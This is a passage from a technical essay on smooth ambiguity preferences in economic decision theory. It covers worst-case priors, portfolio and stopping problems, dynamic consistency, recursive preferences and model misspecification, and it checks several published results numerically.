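so a = 2, 1 and 0 give the profiles (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). With an even prior and a logarithmic φ, the smooth value is (1 + a)(3 − a), which is highest at a = 1, where it is 4. If the opponent commits to a prior first, the value is 5. Wealth is linear in a, U is increasing and R is the usual penalty for the logarithm, so the argument in the proof would show that 4 equals 5.

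Their conclusion still holds in their market when there are finitely many possible drifts, although the proof omits the reason. The final share price has a continuous distribution under every drift, so Lyapunov's theorem applies again and lets the manager average both the costs and the expected utilities of two payoffs. Her set of utility profiles is therefore convex even though U is not concave, and the tangent argument for convex menus applies. Without such a market, for example if she could trade only once and in only two assets, the swap would need a separate proof.

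Källblad avoids the problem by assuming strictly concave utility, which makes expected utility concave in the payoff. The proof by Borgonovo and colleagues follows the same pattern as the one in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, where the expected payoff is linear in the randomised stopping rule, so it is enough that R never falls when expected utility rises.

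### When the penalty is not linear

Step 3 restricts φ to functions for which R(Q, s) is linear in s, such as the power and exponential functions. Borgonovo and colleagues say that the inner problem is then that of an ambiguity-neutral manager. But this holds even without linearity, because R never falls as expected utility rises. Källblad uses only this property to replace the inner problem with ordinary expected utility maximisation.

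For example, R is not linear for the ambiguity function with a corner at 2, but the Bayesian strategy is still the best under each prior. If R had a flat stretch, other strategies could tie with the Bayesian one, but it would still be among the best.

Nonlinearity does affect step 5. The penalised value is R(Q, V(Q)), where V(Q) is the highest expected utility under Q, and computing R may require a search over the multiplier k for each prior. This takes little computation compared with solving the investment problem.

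### How far does the manager's prior move?

Borgonovo and colleagues solve the problem for φ(x) = x^λ/λ, where 1 − λ is relative ambiguity aversion, and for an exponential φ. In both cases, as ambiguity aversion rises, the adjusted probability of the 9% drift falls and the manager holds less stock. They find that one year before the end, moving from low to high ambiguity aversion roughly halves the share of the fund in stock at intermediate wealth levels.

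However, the size of the shift in their power case cannot be right. The tangent formula, Q* ∝ φ′(X)μ, implies that the adjusted odds of the good drift are

4 × (X_good/X_bad)^(−(1 − λ))

where 4 is the odds under the original prior. At an ambiguity aversion of 0.01, their reported probability of 0.733 would require expected utility to be about 10¹⁶ times as high under the good drift as under the bad one. Yet the manager's utility is never below 0.283, and no strategy gives her an expected utility above about 4 under the good drift. The ratio is therefore at most 14, and the adjusted probability is at least 0.795.

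| Relative ambiguity aversion | Reported probability of the good drift | Probability that satisfies the tangent formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.733 | 0.799 |
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.779 |
| 2.2 | 0.086 | 0.645 |

An ambiguity-neutral manager starts with 134% of the fund in stock, so she borrows. At an ambiguity aversion of 2.2, the prior in the last column gives 113%, whereas the reported prior would give 32%. The figures for the exponential function are closer to those the formula gives. With a = 1, the paper reports 0.694 and the formula gives 0.577.

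They also solve eight cases, with the prior, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion each set low or high. On average, raising ambiguity aversion from 0.01 to 0.3 lowers the probability of the good drift by 0.447; raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 increases it by 0.160, and higher risk aversion increases it by 0.035. They conclude that ambiguity aversion has the largest influence. This ranking depends on the same power-case calculations and is doubtful for changes of this size, since the formula gives a drop of only 0.02 for the manager in the table.

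Ambiguity aversion makes an empty fund less likely for this manager. When the probability of the good drift falls from 0.8 to 0.645, she takes less extreme positions, and the chance of an empty fund drops from 13% to about 5% under the bad drift and from 4% to about 1% under the good one. Borgonovo and colleagues say that a pessimistic prior raises κ and so expands the set of outcomes with zero wealth, but the budget condition in their theorem implies that κ falls here, from 0.195 to 0.187.

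### Deciding when to stop

Mazzon and Tankov use a power φ in two examples of deciding when to sell or close an asset.

In one example, an investor holds a stock with a drift of −5%, 5% or 15%, each with prior probability 1/3, and has five years to sell it. The interest rate is 2%. A falling price is evidence of a low drift, so she sells when the price drops to a boundary. Ambiguity aversion raises that boundary, so she sells sooner.

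The other example is a coal-fired power plant with a maximum remaining life of 30 years. Its revenue depends on fuel, electricity and carbon prices, whose paths differ between published climate-transition scenarios. The owner does not know which scenario is true and learns from a noisy signal such as carbon emissions. If she knew the scenario with the highest carbon price was true, she would close the plant immediately. When she has to learn this, she closes it between the second and eighth year. Ambiguity aversion makes her close earlier and reduces the plant's value by a further 10% to 20%.

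The swap relies on randomised stopping rules, but the owner doesn't need to randomise if there are finitely many scenarios. Mazzon and Tankov prove that, in this case, every randomised rule can be replaced by an ordinary one with the same expected payoff under each scenario. With infinitely many scenarios, they can only approximate this. Choosing the rule first or the prior first still gives the same value, but there may not be a best rule paired with a worst prior.

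Duality lets them solve the inner problem with standard methods, working backwards from the final date with the current scenario probabilities as an extra state variable. The power function brings a restriction, though, since the expected payoff must be positive under every scenario. Mazzon and Tankov assume that the owner recovers 30% of the capital cost on closure, because with no such payment the value would be negative in the worst scenario and the method would not apply. (For the exponential function, they print the relative-entropy penalty with a minus sign. It should be a plus, as Borgonovo and colleagues have it.)

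### Markov decision processes

In a *Markov decision process*, a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on the decision maker's actions, and each step has a cost. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, let both the probabilities and the costs depend on an unknown parameter. Their φ is exponential, so the decision maker minimises

(1/γ) log ∫ e^(γC) dμ = max over Q of { E_Q C − KL(Q‖μ)/γ }

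where C is the expected total cost under each model and γ is ambiguity aversion. Because C is a cost, the worst case is now a maximum. Randomised policies again justify the swap, and a standard Bayesian recursion then solves the inner problem.

Their example is a statistician who knows that an event has probability 1/3 or 2/3 and must say which. Each observation costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10. A Bayesian takes one observation if the probability she assigns to 1/3 is between 13/30 and 17/30, and otherwise answers at once. With a prior probability of 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the adjusted probability is 0.232, which is still below 13/30, so the change of prior does not affect her decision here.

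At γ = 0.3, the adjusted probability is exactly 13/30, where a Bayesian is indifferent between answering and observing. Bäuerle and Rieder state that a deterministic policy with the lowest Bayesian cost under the adjusted prior is also optimal under ambiguity, but their claim is false here.

| Policy | Cost if the probability is 1/3 | Cost if it is 2/3 | Cost with ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
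| Answer "2/3" at once | 10 | 0 | 3.56 |
| Observe once, then answer | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Observe with probability 0.36 | 7.98 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

Both deterministic policies have a Bayesian cost of 4.33 under the adjusted prior, but neither is optimal for the ambiguity-averse statistician, who prefers to randomise. The statement is true when the Bayesian's best policy is unique.

Bäuerle and Rieder also use average value at risk, the average cost over the worst models with a given total prior probability. This corresponds to maxmin over a fixed set of priors, none of which gives any model more than a given multiple of its original prior probability. The same swap works, but the criterion is not smooth ambiguity.

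### Incomplete markets

*The Continuous-Time Pre-Commitment KMM Problem in Incomplete Markets* (Guan, Liang and Song, 2022) studies an investor who chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. The market is *incomplete*, meaning that the investor cannot buy every payoff because there are more sources of risk than the traded assets can cover. Both U and φ are concave.

Their method also uses priors but splits the problem differently. They first find the *efficient frontier*, the payoffs that no other payoff beats under every model. Each of these maximises a weighted average of expected utilities across the models. The weights, rescaled to sum to one, form a prior, so finding the frontier means solving one Bayesian problem for each prior. They then choose the point on the frontier with the highest ∫ φ(X) dμ. Because the frontier is not a simple budget line, they define a modified conjugate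 function to obtain a dual problem. They prove that a unique solution exists under an assumption on the frontier and a condition on φ at high utilities, which power functions with exponents between 0 and 1 satisfy.

For a normal prior over the drift, they derive explicit strategies for several utility functions. The investor's final wealth depends on a quadratic function of the observed market state, or on a linear one if she treats the drift as known. Part of this difference comes from uncertainty about the drift alone. In the complete market with power utility, an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian's wealth is a power of the average likelihood, and with a normal prior the logarithm of that likelihood is also quadratic. Ambiguity aversion changes the coefficients of the quadratic. Guan and colleagues find that it makes the investor accept less wealth when returns are near what she expects in exchange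 for more when they are far from it.

### Fitting statistical models

Someone who fits a statistical model wants parameters with a low expected loss on new data, but has only a sample. *Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set around the sample. In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) match this method to maxmin expected utility. They match a version that penalises distant distributions to variational preferences.

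They then add a smooth ambiguity criterion. Every possible distribution of the data is a model, and the weights on these distributions come from a *Dirichlet process*, a standard Bayesian prior over distributions, updated on the sample. The mean of the updated prior mixes the sample with an initial guess. With 90 observations and a prior strength of 10, for example, the sample gets 90% of the weight. An ambiguity-neutral analyst therefore minimises a weighted average of the loss on the sample and the expected loss under the guess, which is a form of ordinary regularisation. An ambiguity-averse analyst applies an increasing convex φ to the expected loss under each distribution before averaging. (The function is convex because she is minimising losses.)

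Bariletto and colleagues do not search for a worst prior. They approximate the criterion and minimise it with gradient methods. The adjusted prior appears all the same. If p ranges over the distributions and L_p is the expected loss under p, the gradient of the criterion is

∫ φ′(L_p) ∇L_p dμ(p)

This is, up to scale, the ordinary Bayesian gradient under the adjusted prior for the current parameters. Each step therefore puts extra weight on distributions that the parameters fit badly. A few faulty observations can receive this extra weight, so the authors add a procedure that filters out badly fitting observations during training.

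### What does a search over priors cost?

With two models, the search is over one number, the prior probability of one of them. For each action, R(Q, E_Q X) is quasiconvex in the prior, and the maximum of quasiconvex functions is quasiconvex, so the penalised value falls to its minimum and then rises. A method that shrinks the interval by about 38% at each step finds the prior to within 0.001 after solving about 15 Bayesian problems.

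With many models, the search has many dimensions, one fewer than the number of models. Mazzon and Tankov report that one evaluation of the power plant's expected value takes about 40 seconds on a laptop and that the search takes about 100 iterations, or a little over an hour. Their search routine does not use derivatives, but these would take almost no extra computation, since the slopes of V(Q) are the expected utilities of the Bayesian's best action under the different models.

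Repeatedly solving the Bayesian problem and updating the prior to the adjusted prior for the solution need not converge. In the example with two claims and a logarithmic φ, odds of o for θ₁ lead to new odds of 1/(16o), so an iteration that starts from an even prior alternates forever between odds of 1 and 1/16. Taking the geometric mean of the old and new odds gives the correct odds, 1/4, in one step, although other problems may need a different correction.

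Optimising ∫ φ(X) dμ directly requires no search over priors, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of models. It is usually the better choice for a one-time decision with few variables. It can even work for the fund manager, whose payoff depends only on the final share price. She can divide the range of final prices into, say, 200 intervals, replace U by its envelope and choose wealth in each interval, which is a concave problem with one budget constraint. But a stopping rule or a policy for a Markov decision process may depend on the whole history, and the smooth objective does not allow the usual backward calculation. For these problems, the search over priors is worth the extra computation because each inner problem can be solved by backward calculation.

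With a continuum of models, the adjusted prior is a function, so a general search requires some approximation. One exception is an investor with power functions for both u and v and a normal prior over the market price of risk. If the expectations are finite, the expected utility of the Bayesian strategy is the exponential of a quadratic function of θ, so the adjusted prior is also normal and the search is over its mean and variance. In other cases one can use a grid or a sample of models, as Bariletto and colleagues do with distributions.

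## Does the equivalence survive when information arrives over time?

Backward induction solves the inner problem because a Bayesian who reconsiders her plan partway through, using her updated beliefs, will choose to continue with it. The smooth decision maker often chooses a different plan when she reconsiders, so the equivalence may hold only at the time she makes her original plan.

### A plan she would abandon

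The investor again faces a drift of 9% or 3%, with an even prior, a ten-year horizon, a square-root ambiguity function and an adjusted probability of 0.284 for the good drift. If the stock grows at a rate halfway between the two drifts, it is up 28% after five years and 63% after ten. These prices favour neither drift, so her posterior probability of the good drift stays at one half.

The table gives her stock holding as a multiple of wealth, with the adjusted probability of the good drift in brackets. In one column she follows the plan she made at the start, and in the other she reapplies the smooth rule at each date.

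| Date | Plan made at the start | Rule applied afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.48 (0.284) | 6.48 (0.284) |
| End of year 5 | 5.13 (0.284) | 5.91 (0.393) |
| End of year 9 | 4.33 (0.284) | 5.44 (0.480) |
| End of year 10 | 4.18 (0.284) | 5.33 (0.500) |

In both columns, her holding at the end of year 10 is a weighted average of the two Merton fractions, 8 and 2.67. The plan uses weights of 0.284 and 0.716, which gives 4.18. The fresh calculation weights them equally, which gives 5.33. With no time left, her expected utility is the same under both drifts, so φ has the same slope at both and the weights need no adjustment.

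Let μ_t be her posterior at date t, X₀(θ) the plan's expected utility under model θ as of the start, and X_t(θ) the expected utility under θ, as of date t, of the strategy she would then choose. The plan weights the models in proportion to φ′(X₀)μ_t, while the fresh calculation weights them in proportion to φ′(X_t)μ_t. If φ is linear, the two sets of weights agree whatever the news, but in general they do not.

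The temptation to switch is small here. At the end of year 5 she values each euro of wealth at €2.48 if she switches and €2.44 if she keeps to the plan.

Such reversals can still make information unwelcome. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give an example with an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays $100 unless the ball drawn is red, and another pays $100 unless it is black. With φ(x) = log(1 + x), utility equal to money and a uniform prior over the share of black balls, the decision maker prefers the bet against red, which has a known two-thirds chance of winning. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet against red wins only if the ball is black and the bet against black wins only if it is red, and she switches to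 the bet against black.

Savochkin and colleagues update each model but leave its weight unchanged. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule too shrinks the margin, but she still switches (3.89 against 3.84). If she foresees the switch, she would pay up to about $2.90 not to hear whether the ball is yellow, whereas a Bayesian who faces a decision on her own never pays to avoid information.

### Does the worst-case form restore consistency?

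The equivalence holds when the investor chooses her plan at the start, but not when she reconsiders it later. The plan is optimal for a Bayesian with the prior (0.284, 0.716), who still wants to follow it in years 5 and 10, so the search over priors finds it correctly. But the smooth investor's own prior is even, and when she reconsiders in year 5, she prefers a different plan.

In the game, the imaginary opponent picks a prior at the start and cannot change it. If he could choose again in year 5, with a penalty for departing from the decision maker's posterior, he would raise the probability of the good drift from 0.284 to 0.393. The worst-case formula and the average give every plan the same value at every date, so if either is inconsistent over time, both are.

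Robust control avoids the problem when the opponent faces the same penalty κ for distorting the models as for distorting the prior. The value −κ log E[e^(−u/κ)] then ranks plans as expected utility does with −e^(−u/κ) in place of u, so it is consistent. But equal penalties also remove the sensitivity to disagreement between models that smooth ambiguity preferences were meant to capture. Hansen and Miao show that such an opponent changes the predictive distribution but not the posterior over models given the outcome.

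### Keeping to the plan

Savochkin and colleagues quote the economist Marciano Siniscalchi's remark that a modeller of ambiguity can have "any two out of three" properties: full generality in attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (another name for time consistency), and *consequentialism*, which means that payoffs in cases that can no longer occur do not influence later choices. The proposed solutions differ in which property they give up.

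The simplest approach is commitment, where the investor makes her plan at the start and binds herself to it, perhaps by instructing a fund manager. The equivalence then holds in full because she makes only one choice. Bäuerle and Mahayni's solution is of this kind.

If she cannot bind herself, she can still follow the plan of her own accord, provided she updates her beliefs in an unusual way. Savochkin and colleagues describe a rule that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff published in 2009. In the notation used here, her belief at date t is proportional to

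μ_t(θ) × φ′(X₀(θ)) / φ′(X_t(θ))

where X_t now refers to the rest of the original plan. When she applies the smooth rule to this belief, the factor φ′(X_t) cancels and she is left with the weights of the original plan. In the example, her stated probability of the good drift would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.37 in year 5 and 0.284 in year 10, although prices have told her nothing.

This gives up consequentialism. An investor who starts at the end of year 10 with the same prior and price record gives the good drift probability one half. Our investor gives it 0.284 because of how her expected utility looked ten years earlier. Her beliefs now also depend on φ, so the model no longer separates information from attitude toward ambiguity.

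### Playing against one's later selves

The investor can predict what she will do later and choose the best action given that prediction, instead of binding herself to a plan. *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection for Smooth Ambiguity Preferences* defines an equilibrium strategy in these terms. Suppose that at some date she departs from the strategy for a short time h and then returns to it. The strategy is an equilibrium if no such departure, at any date, raises her value at a positive rate as h shrinks to zero.

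In the solution, she weights the models at each date by φ′(g)μ_t, where g(θ) is the expected utility under model θ of following the equilibrium strategy from then on. This is the tangent formula recalculated at every moment, so near the final date she uses her actual posterior, as in the last row of the table.

When the prior over the drift is normal and utility is exponential, the strategy has a closed form. Suppose u and v are both exponential, with v twice as risk averse as u. Volatility is 15%, the interest rate is zero, the horizon is ten years, and the prior standard deviation of the drift is 3 percentage points. The next table compares three investors, with amounts shown relative to what each would hold if she were certain of the drift estimate that the data support.

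| Investor | At the start | At the end, if the estimate is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Averse, commits to her plan | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Averse, equilibrium strategy | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The equilibrium investor starts out slightly more cautious than the one who commits. She knows she will hold more stock later, so her expected utility differs more between high and low drifts, which makes her initial weights more pessimistic.

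The equilibrium strategy is worse than the committed plan, which is the best plan as judged at the start, but she never wants to make a brief deviation from the equilibrium strategy. Each date has its own adjusted posterior, and these posteriors are not successive updates of a single prior, so she does not behave like any one Bayesian over the ten years.

### Applying the rule one step at a time

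Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed another solution in 2009, which changes the preferences themselves. The decision maker values the last period first and works backwards. If C_(t+1) is the value she will assign next period, after the next piece of news, then

C_t = φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(E_θ[C_(t+1)]) dμ_t )

Economists call this *recursive smooth ambiguity*. It satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism because the value a decision maker assigns today depends on the future only through the values she will assign then.

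However, it is a different rule from the original one. Consider the urn bet with profile (4, 1), an even prior and the square root. Before the bet, someone draws a ball, shows it to the decision maker and puts it back. She cannot change the bet. After a black ball, her posterior is (0.8, 0.2) and the bet is worth 3.24. After a white ball, her posterior is (0.36, 0.64) and the bet is worth 1.86. Before the draw, the expectation of these two values is 2.55 under θ₁ and 2.03 under θ₂, and the smooth rule values this profile at 2.28.

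Without the preliminary draw, the bet is worth 2.25. The original rule gives the same value with the draw, since the outcomes and their probabilities don't change. The recursive rule gives a higher value with the draw because the draw splits the ambiguity into two smaller parts, and the deduction for ambiguity grows faster than the disagreement that causes it.

The worst-case form applies at each step. For the first draw, the opponent's prior is (0.47, 0.53), which is close to even because one draw changes her prospects only a little. If the ball is black, his prior for the second draw is (2/3, 1/3). Updating (0.47, 0.53) on a black ball would give θ₁ probability 0.78 instead of 2/3, so the opponent's two choices do not come from one prior. He chooses again, with a new penalty, each time information arrives.

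In models without a final date, the recursion defines the value in terms of itself, and a solution may not exist or may not be unique. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* proves that smooth ambiguity has exactly one solution in a widely used model by Nengjiu Ju and Jianjun Miao, where consumption growth switches between unobserved high-growth and low-growth regimes. However, the recursion has no solution if the low-growth regime is shorter and gross growth is 8.3% higher in both regimes.

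### When the original rule is already consistent

Savochkin and colleagues ask when the original smooth rule satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. They assume that φ is smooth and strictly concave and that a signal tells the decision maker which of two events has happened. There are three cases.

- The signal itself involves no ambiguity, as when it reveals which of two groups contains the true model and she has a definite probability for each group.
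- No ambiguity remains after the signal, because all her models agree on what follows it.
- φ is exponential, which means constant absolute ambiguity aversion, and her beliefs satisfy a further condition.

The first two are trivial, because one of the two periods has no ambiguity. The third needs more explanation. Let p be the probability of one event under a given model, X₁ the expected utility if it happens and X₂ the expected utility if it does not. The model's expected utility is pX₁ + (1 − p)X₂. An exponential φ turns this sum into a product,

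e^(−apX₁) × e^(−a(1−p)X₂)

so the payoffs after one event enter separately from the payoffs after the other. But p multiplies a. In models where the event is more likely, she therefore acts as if she were more ambiguity averse about what follows it, and the condition on beliefs has to offset this. It requires that she rank the payoffs after the event in the same way whatever p is.

In an example from the paper, p is either 1/3 or 2/3, and one of two outcomes follows the event. When p is 1/3, the chance of the first outcome is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. When p is 2/3, that chance is the average of two independent draws from the same two values, which makes it less uncertain. The lower uncertainty exactly offsets the larger p.

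Ordinary learning does not satisfy the condition. In the market with two drifts, suppose the event is a rise in the share price over the next month. Each drift gives this event a different probability, so anyone who knows p also knows the drift. The condition requires the investor to rank all later payoffs the same way under a 9% drift as under a 3% drift, but a payoff that rises with the share price is more attractive under 9%. So even an exponential φ leaves this investor inconsistent.

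The theorem excludes beliefs that put too much weight on models in which one event is almost impossible. Savochkin and colleagues note that without this restriction, one can construct counterexamples with power or logarithmic functions, but they regard the practical relevance of these examples as unclear. With more than two possible signals, different cases can apply to different signals, so the theorem is somewhat less restrictive.

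Maxmin expected utility has a similar problem. In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that it is consistent if and only if the set of probabilities is *rectangular*, meaning that the opponent can combine any permitted probability of the signal with any permitted probabilities for what follows. For example, suppose that black has probability 1/2 on both draws from the urn under θ₁ and 1/8 on both under θ₂. A rectangular set that contains both models must also include a probability of 1/2 on the first draw followed by 1/8 on the second, as if the urn could change between draws. A decision maker who is sure that the urn stays the same must therefore either accept inconsistency or use a set that ignores this knowledge.

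### Monotone preferences

The recursive rule also restricts φ if we add the seemingly mild requirement that preferences be *monotone*. This means that the decision maker weakly prefers one plan to another whenever it gives her at least as much total discounted utility in every state of the world.

The recursive rule with the square root violates this. Suppose there is no discounting, and one plan gives her a sure unit of utility this year and the urn bet next year. A second plan gives her nothing this year, and both the bet and the sure unit next year. The two plans give the same total utility in every state, but the rule values the first at 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and the second at 3.331, because the extra unit makes her less ambiguity averse only if it arrives together with the bet. If we took 0.05 units away from the second plan in every state, she would still prefer it, although it would then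 give less total utility than the first in every state. With the exponential function and a = 1, both plans are worth 2.645.

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove the general result. They assume that preferences are recursive and monotone, and that a sure consumption today does not change how the decision maker ranks what comes after it. Then adding a constant to utility in every state must raise the value by that constant, so her ambiguity aversion is constant in the absolute sense. If she is also averse to uncertainty, her preferences must be variational:

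V = u(c₀) + β × min over p of { E_p[V′] + c(p) }

where c₀ is consumption today, β the discount factor, V′ next period's value, p a probability distribution over next period's shock and c(p) its cost. The value of the whole plan at the start is also variational, with its own cost function. The result still holds when the decision maker learns, in which case the costs depend on what she has observed.

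Only a linear or exponential φ gives variational preferences, so a recursive smooth decision maker who is monotone and averse to uncertainty either is ambiguity neutral or faces an entropy penalty at every step. The connection to robust control is closer here than in a single decision, where she may use any concave φ. Marinacci and colleagues conclude that a researcher who wants both recursion and ambiguity aversion that varies with welfare has to weaken monotonicity.

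### Why the adjustment vanishes over short periods

The recursive rule applies φ to one period at a time, so the deduction for ambiguity depends on the length of the period. Suppose an investor has logarithmic utility, puts all her wealth in the stock with the 9% or 3% drift, and uses an exponential φ with a = 10. If we ignore learning, her deduction for ambiguity is 0.44% a year when a period is a year, 0.04% a year when it is a month, and 0.002% a year when it is a day. The deduction for risk is 1.1% a year in all three cases.

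Over a short period of length ε, the expected growth of wealth under the two drifts differs by an amount proportional to ε. The deduction for ambiguity depends on the variance of these expectations across models, which is proportional to ε². There are 1/ε periods in a year, so the yearly deduction for ambiguity is proportional to ε and disappears as ε goes to zero. The variance of the price shocks within one period is proportional to ε, so the yearly deduction for risk does not disappear. In continuous time, a recursive investor with a fixed φ therefore always acts as if she were ambiguity neutral, as our investor does at the end of year 10.

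Costis Skiadas reached this conclusion in a 2013 paper, but smooth ambiguity aversion can still matter for small gambles. *Does Uncertainty Vanish in the Small?* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2011) considers a single bet whose stakes shrink while the decision maker's uncertainty about the odds stays the same. The deductions for risk and for ambiguity both fall with the square of the stake, so neither becomes negligible next to the other. Ambiguity vanishes relative to risk only if the models converge to a single model.

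This happens when we approximate a share price by small up and down moves. With yearly moves, the probability of an up move is 0.8 under the 9% drift and 0.6 under the 3% drift. With daily moves, the probabilities are 0.519 and 0.506, and both approach one half as the moves become more frequent. The two models are nearly the same over a single day but differ greatly over ten years.

### Rescaling the penalty

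Hansen and Miao argue that there is little reason to hold the penalty fixed when the period changes. With a fixed penalty, the opponent is penalized as much for changing the prior over the drifts when the period is a day as when it is a year, but the change does much less harm in a day. As the period gets shorter, he therefore stops changing the prior. Hansen and Miao make the penalty proportional to the length of the period by replacing κ with κε. For the smooth rule, this means replacing the ambiguity aversion a with a/ε. In the stock example, the deduction is then 0.44% a year for periods of any length.

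In the limit they obtain an equation for V, the value of the decision maker's future consumption. When her willingness to shift consumption over time, the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, equals one, it is

0 = δ log(c/V) − (1/a) log E_t[e^(−aν(θ))] − ½ρs²

Here c is current consumption, δ the rate at which she discounts the future, ν(θ) the expected growth rate of V under model θ, s the volatility of V and ρ her relative risk aversion. E_t averages over the models with her current posterior μ_t. The last term is the deduction for risk. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the middle term equals

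min over Q of { E_Q ν + KL(Q‖μ_t)/a }

The equivalence therefore survives in continuous time, but it holds separately at each moment. The opponent multiplies the decision maker's posterior by a factor proportional to e^(−aν(θ)), which gives more weight to models under which her value grows slowly. The exponential function now applies to growth rates instead of levels of utility. As a grows without limit, the term becomes the lowest growth rate under any model she still considers possible. This is a continuous-time form of maxmin that Zengjing Chen and Epstein introduced in 2002.

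Hansen and Miao argue that the limit doesn't describe someone infinitely averse to ambiguity, even though a/ε goes to infinity. They compare this to discounting. The discount factor over a period goes to one as the period shrinks, but this doesn't mean people stop discounting, because the discount *rate* stays the same. They call their scaling ad hoc and concede that no way of carrying ambiguity aversion from one period length to another is perfect.

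The analogy answers the objection about infinite aversion, but another problem remains. In the original theory φ is a taste, which an experimenter could measure with one-off bets and then use in any other problem. The rescaled a is a rate, so to use a measured φ in a continuous-time model, an economist would also have to decide how long a period the experimental bet represents, which the theory does not specify.

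### What a recursive investor holds

Hansen and Miao (2022), in *Asset pricing under smooth ambiguity in continuous time*, apply the equation to an investor who learns about a stock's unknown average return. Let z be her current estimate of that return, Σ the variance of her posterior, σ the stock's volatility and r the interest rate. If she ignored what she will learn later, she would invest this fraction of her wealth in the stock:

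(z − r) / (ρσ² + aΣ)

Risk aversion ρ multiplies the variance of the price shocks, σ², and ambiguity aversion a multiplies the variance of the investor's estimate. In the example, σ is 18%, ρ is 5 and the initial standard deviation of her estimate is 10 percentage points. For an expected excess return of 5%, the formula puts 31% of her wealth in the risky asset at a = 0, 26% at a = 3 and 23% at a = 6.

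Her hedging demand is negative here because she is more risk averse than a log investor. Ambiguity aversion brings it closer to zero, which partly offsets the lower first component. In Hansen and Miao's numerical results, her total holding is lower at a = 6 than without ambiguity aversion.

Economists can use the adjusted posterior to judge which values of a are reasonable. It lowers the expected excess return by about 20% at a = 3 and by a little over 30% at a = 6. They can then ask whether the investor's data could plausibly rule out an error of that size.

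Ambiguity also affects prices when investors have these preferences. Hansen and Miao find that the extra expected return investors demand for exposure to a shock has a risk component and an ambiguity component. When there is one observed series, the ambiguity component per unit of exposure is

(E_t[drift] − E_Q*[drift]) / volatility

where Q* is the adjusted posterior. Suppose the series has a drift of 9% or 3% and a volatility of 15%, the posterior is even, and the adjusted posterior gives the good drift a probability of 0.4. The expected drift falls from 6% to 5.4%, so the ambiguity component is 0.04. An asset whose return moves one for one with the series would have to offer an extra 0.6% a year.

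At any single date, the investor's choice depends only on the sum ρσ² + aΣ, so an observer could mistake ambiguity aversion for higher risk aversion. The two become distinguishable over time because Σ falls as she learns. In the example with a = 3, ambiguity adds 0.93 to her effective risk aversion at the start and 0.23 after ten years of data.

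## Does a worst case over priors protect against models that are all wrong?

In Hansen and Miao's example, ambiguity adds less and less to the investor's caution because she learns the stock's average return. If that average is not constant, her estimate would still become more precise without becoming right, and the added caution would still fade. The worst-case form of the smooth rule does not protect her from this error, because it changes only the weights on the models she has listed.

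Hansen and Sargent use "ambiguity" to mean doubt about the prior and "misspecification" to mean doubt about the likelihood, which is the probabilities each model assigns to outcomes. A decision maker can have either doubt without the other.

### A bet that both models get wrong

Suppose the urn's eight balls come in three colours. Under θ₁, four are black, two red and two white. Under θ₂, one is black, two red and five white. The bet on black still has the profile (4, 1). A bet on red with the same prize has the profile (2, 2), because there are two red balls under both models.

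The smooth rule values the bet on red at 2 for every φ, because every mixture of the two models gives red a probability of 1/4, whatever prior the opponent chooses. Suppose the urn holds two black balls, six white and no red. The bet on red is then worthless, yet a smooth decision maker prefers it to a sure 1.5 however ambiguity averse she is. If one action has higher expected utility than another under every listed model, the smooth rule ranks it higher too. The rule also never values an action below its lowest expected utility under the listed models, so it values the bet on black at 1 or more, even though the bet would be worth nothing if the urn held no black balls.

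Learning does not correct the mistake. Suppose she watches forty draws, with replacement, and sees ten black balls, thirty white and no red. The odds in favour of θ₂ are now about 800,000 to 1, and she still values the bet on red at 2. Forty draws without red have a probability of about 1 in 100,000 under either model, but Bayes' rule compares the listed models only with each other. Hashidate cites a 1966 result by Robert Berk that when the truth is not on the list, the posterior settles on the listed model with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. The smooth rule then becomes ordinary expected utility under a wrong model.

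### An opponent who changes the models

Robust control began with this other kind of error, in the engineer's equations for how a system responds to her controls. In 1973 David Jacobson linked controlling linear systems under an exponential criterion to games against an opponent who disturbs those equations. Peter Whittle developed the exponential criterion further, and in 2000 Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis extended the robust approach to random systems, using relative entropy to limit the opponent.

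The stock with 15% volatility shows what he does. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility puts all her wealth in the stock for a year. If the opponent lowers the drift by d, her expected utility falls by d, and the relative entropy of his version from hers is d²/(2σ²). With a price of λ per unit of relative entropy, he minimises

−d + λd²/(2σ²)

so he chooses d = σ²/λ, and her value falls by σ²/(2λ). For λ = 0.5, he lowers the drift by 4.5 percentage points and the deduction is 2.25 points. The two possible drifts, 9% and 3%, become 4.5% and −1.5%. An opponent who could only reweight the two drifts could never bring the expected drift below 3%.

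A cut of 4.5 points is large, but it would be hard to detect in ten years of prices. A statistician who used those prices to decide whether the drift was 9% or 4.5% would be wrong about 32% of the time. Hansen and Sargent have proposed using such error rates to choose the penalty, so that the decision maker guards only against models that her data could not easily reject.

Fearing that every model is wrong does not always change what a decision maker does. Hansen and Sargent consider a forecaster with a normal model who wants a small squared error. Her worst-case model raises the variance of what she is forecasting but leaves its conditional mean unchanged, so her best forecast stays the same. Similarly, *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) shows that, in large samples, estimation rules that are optimal under a researcher's model remain optimal when she distrusts it.

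### One penalty in two parts

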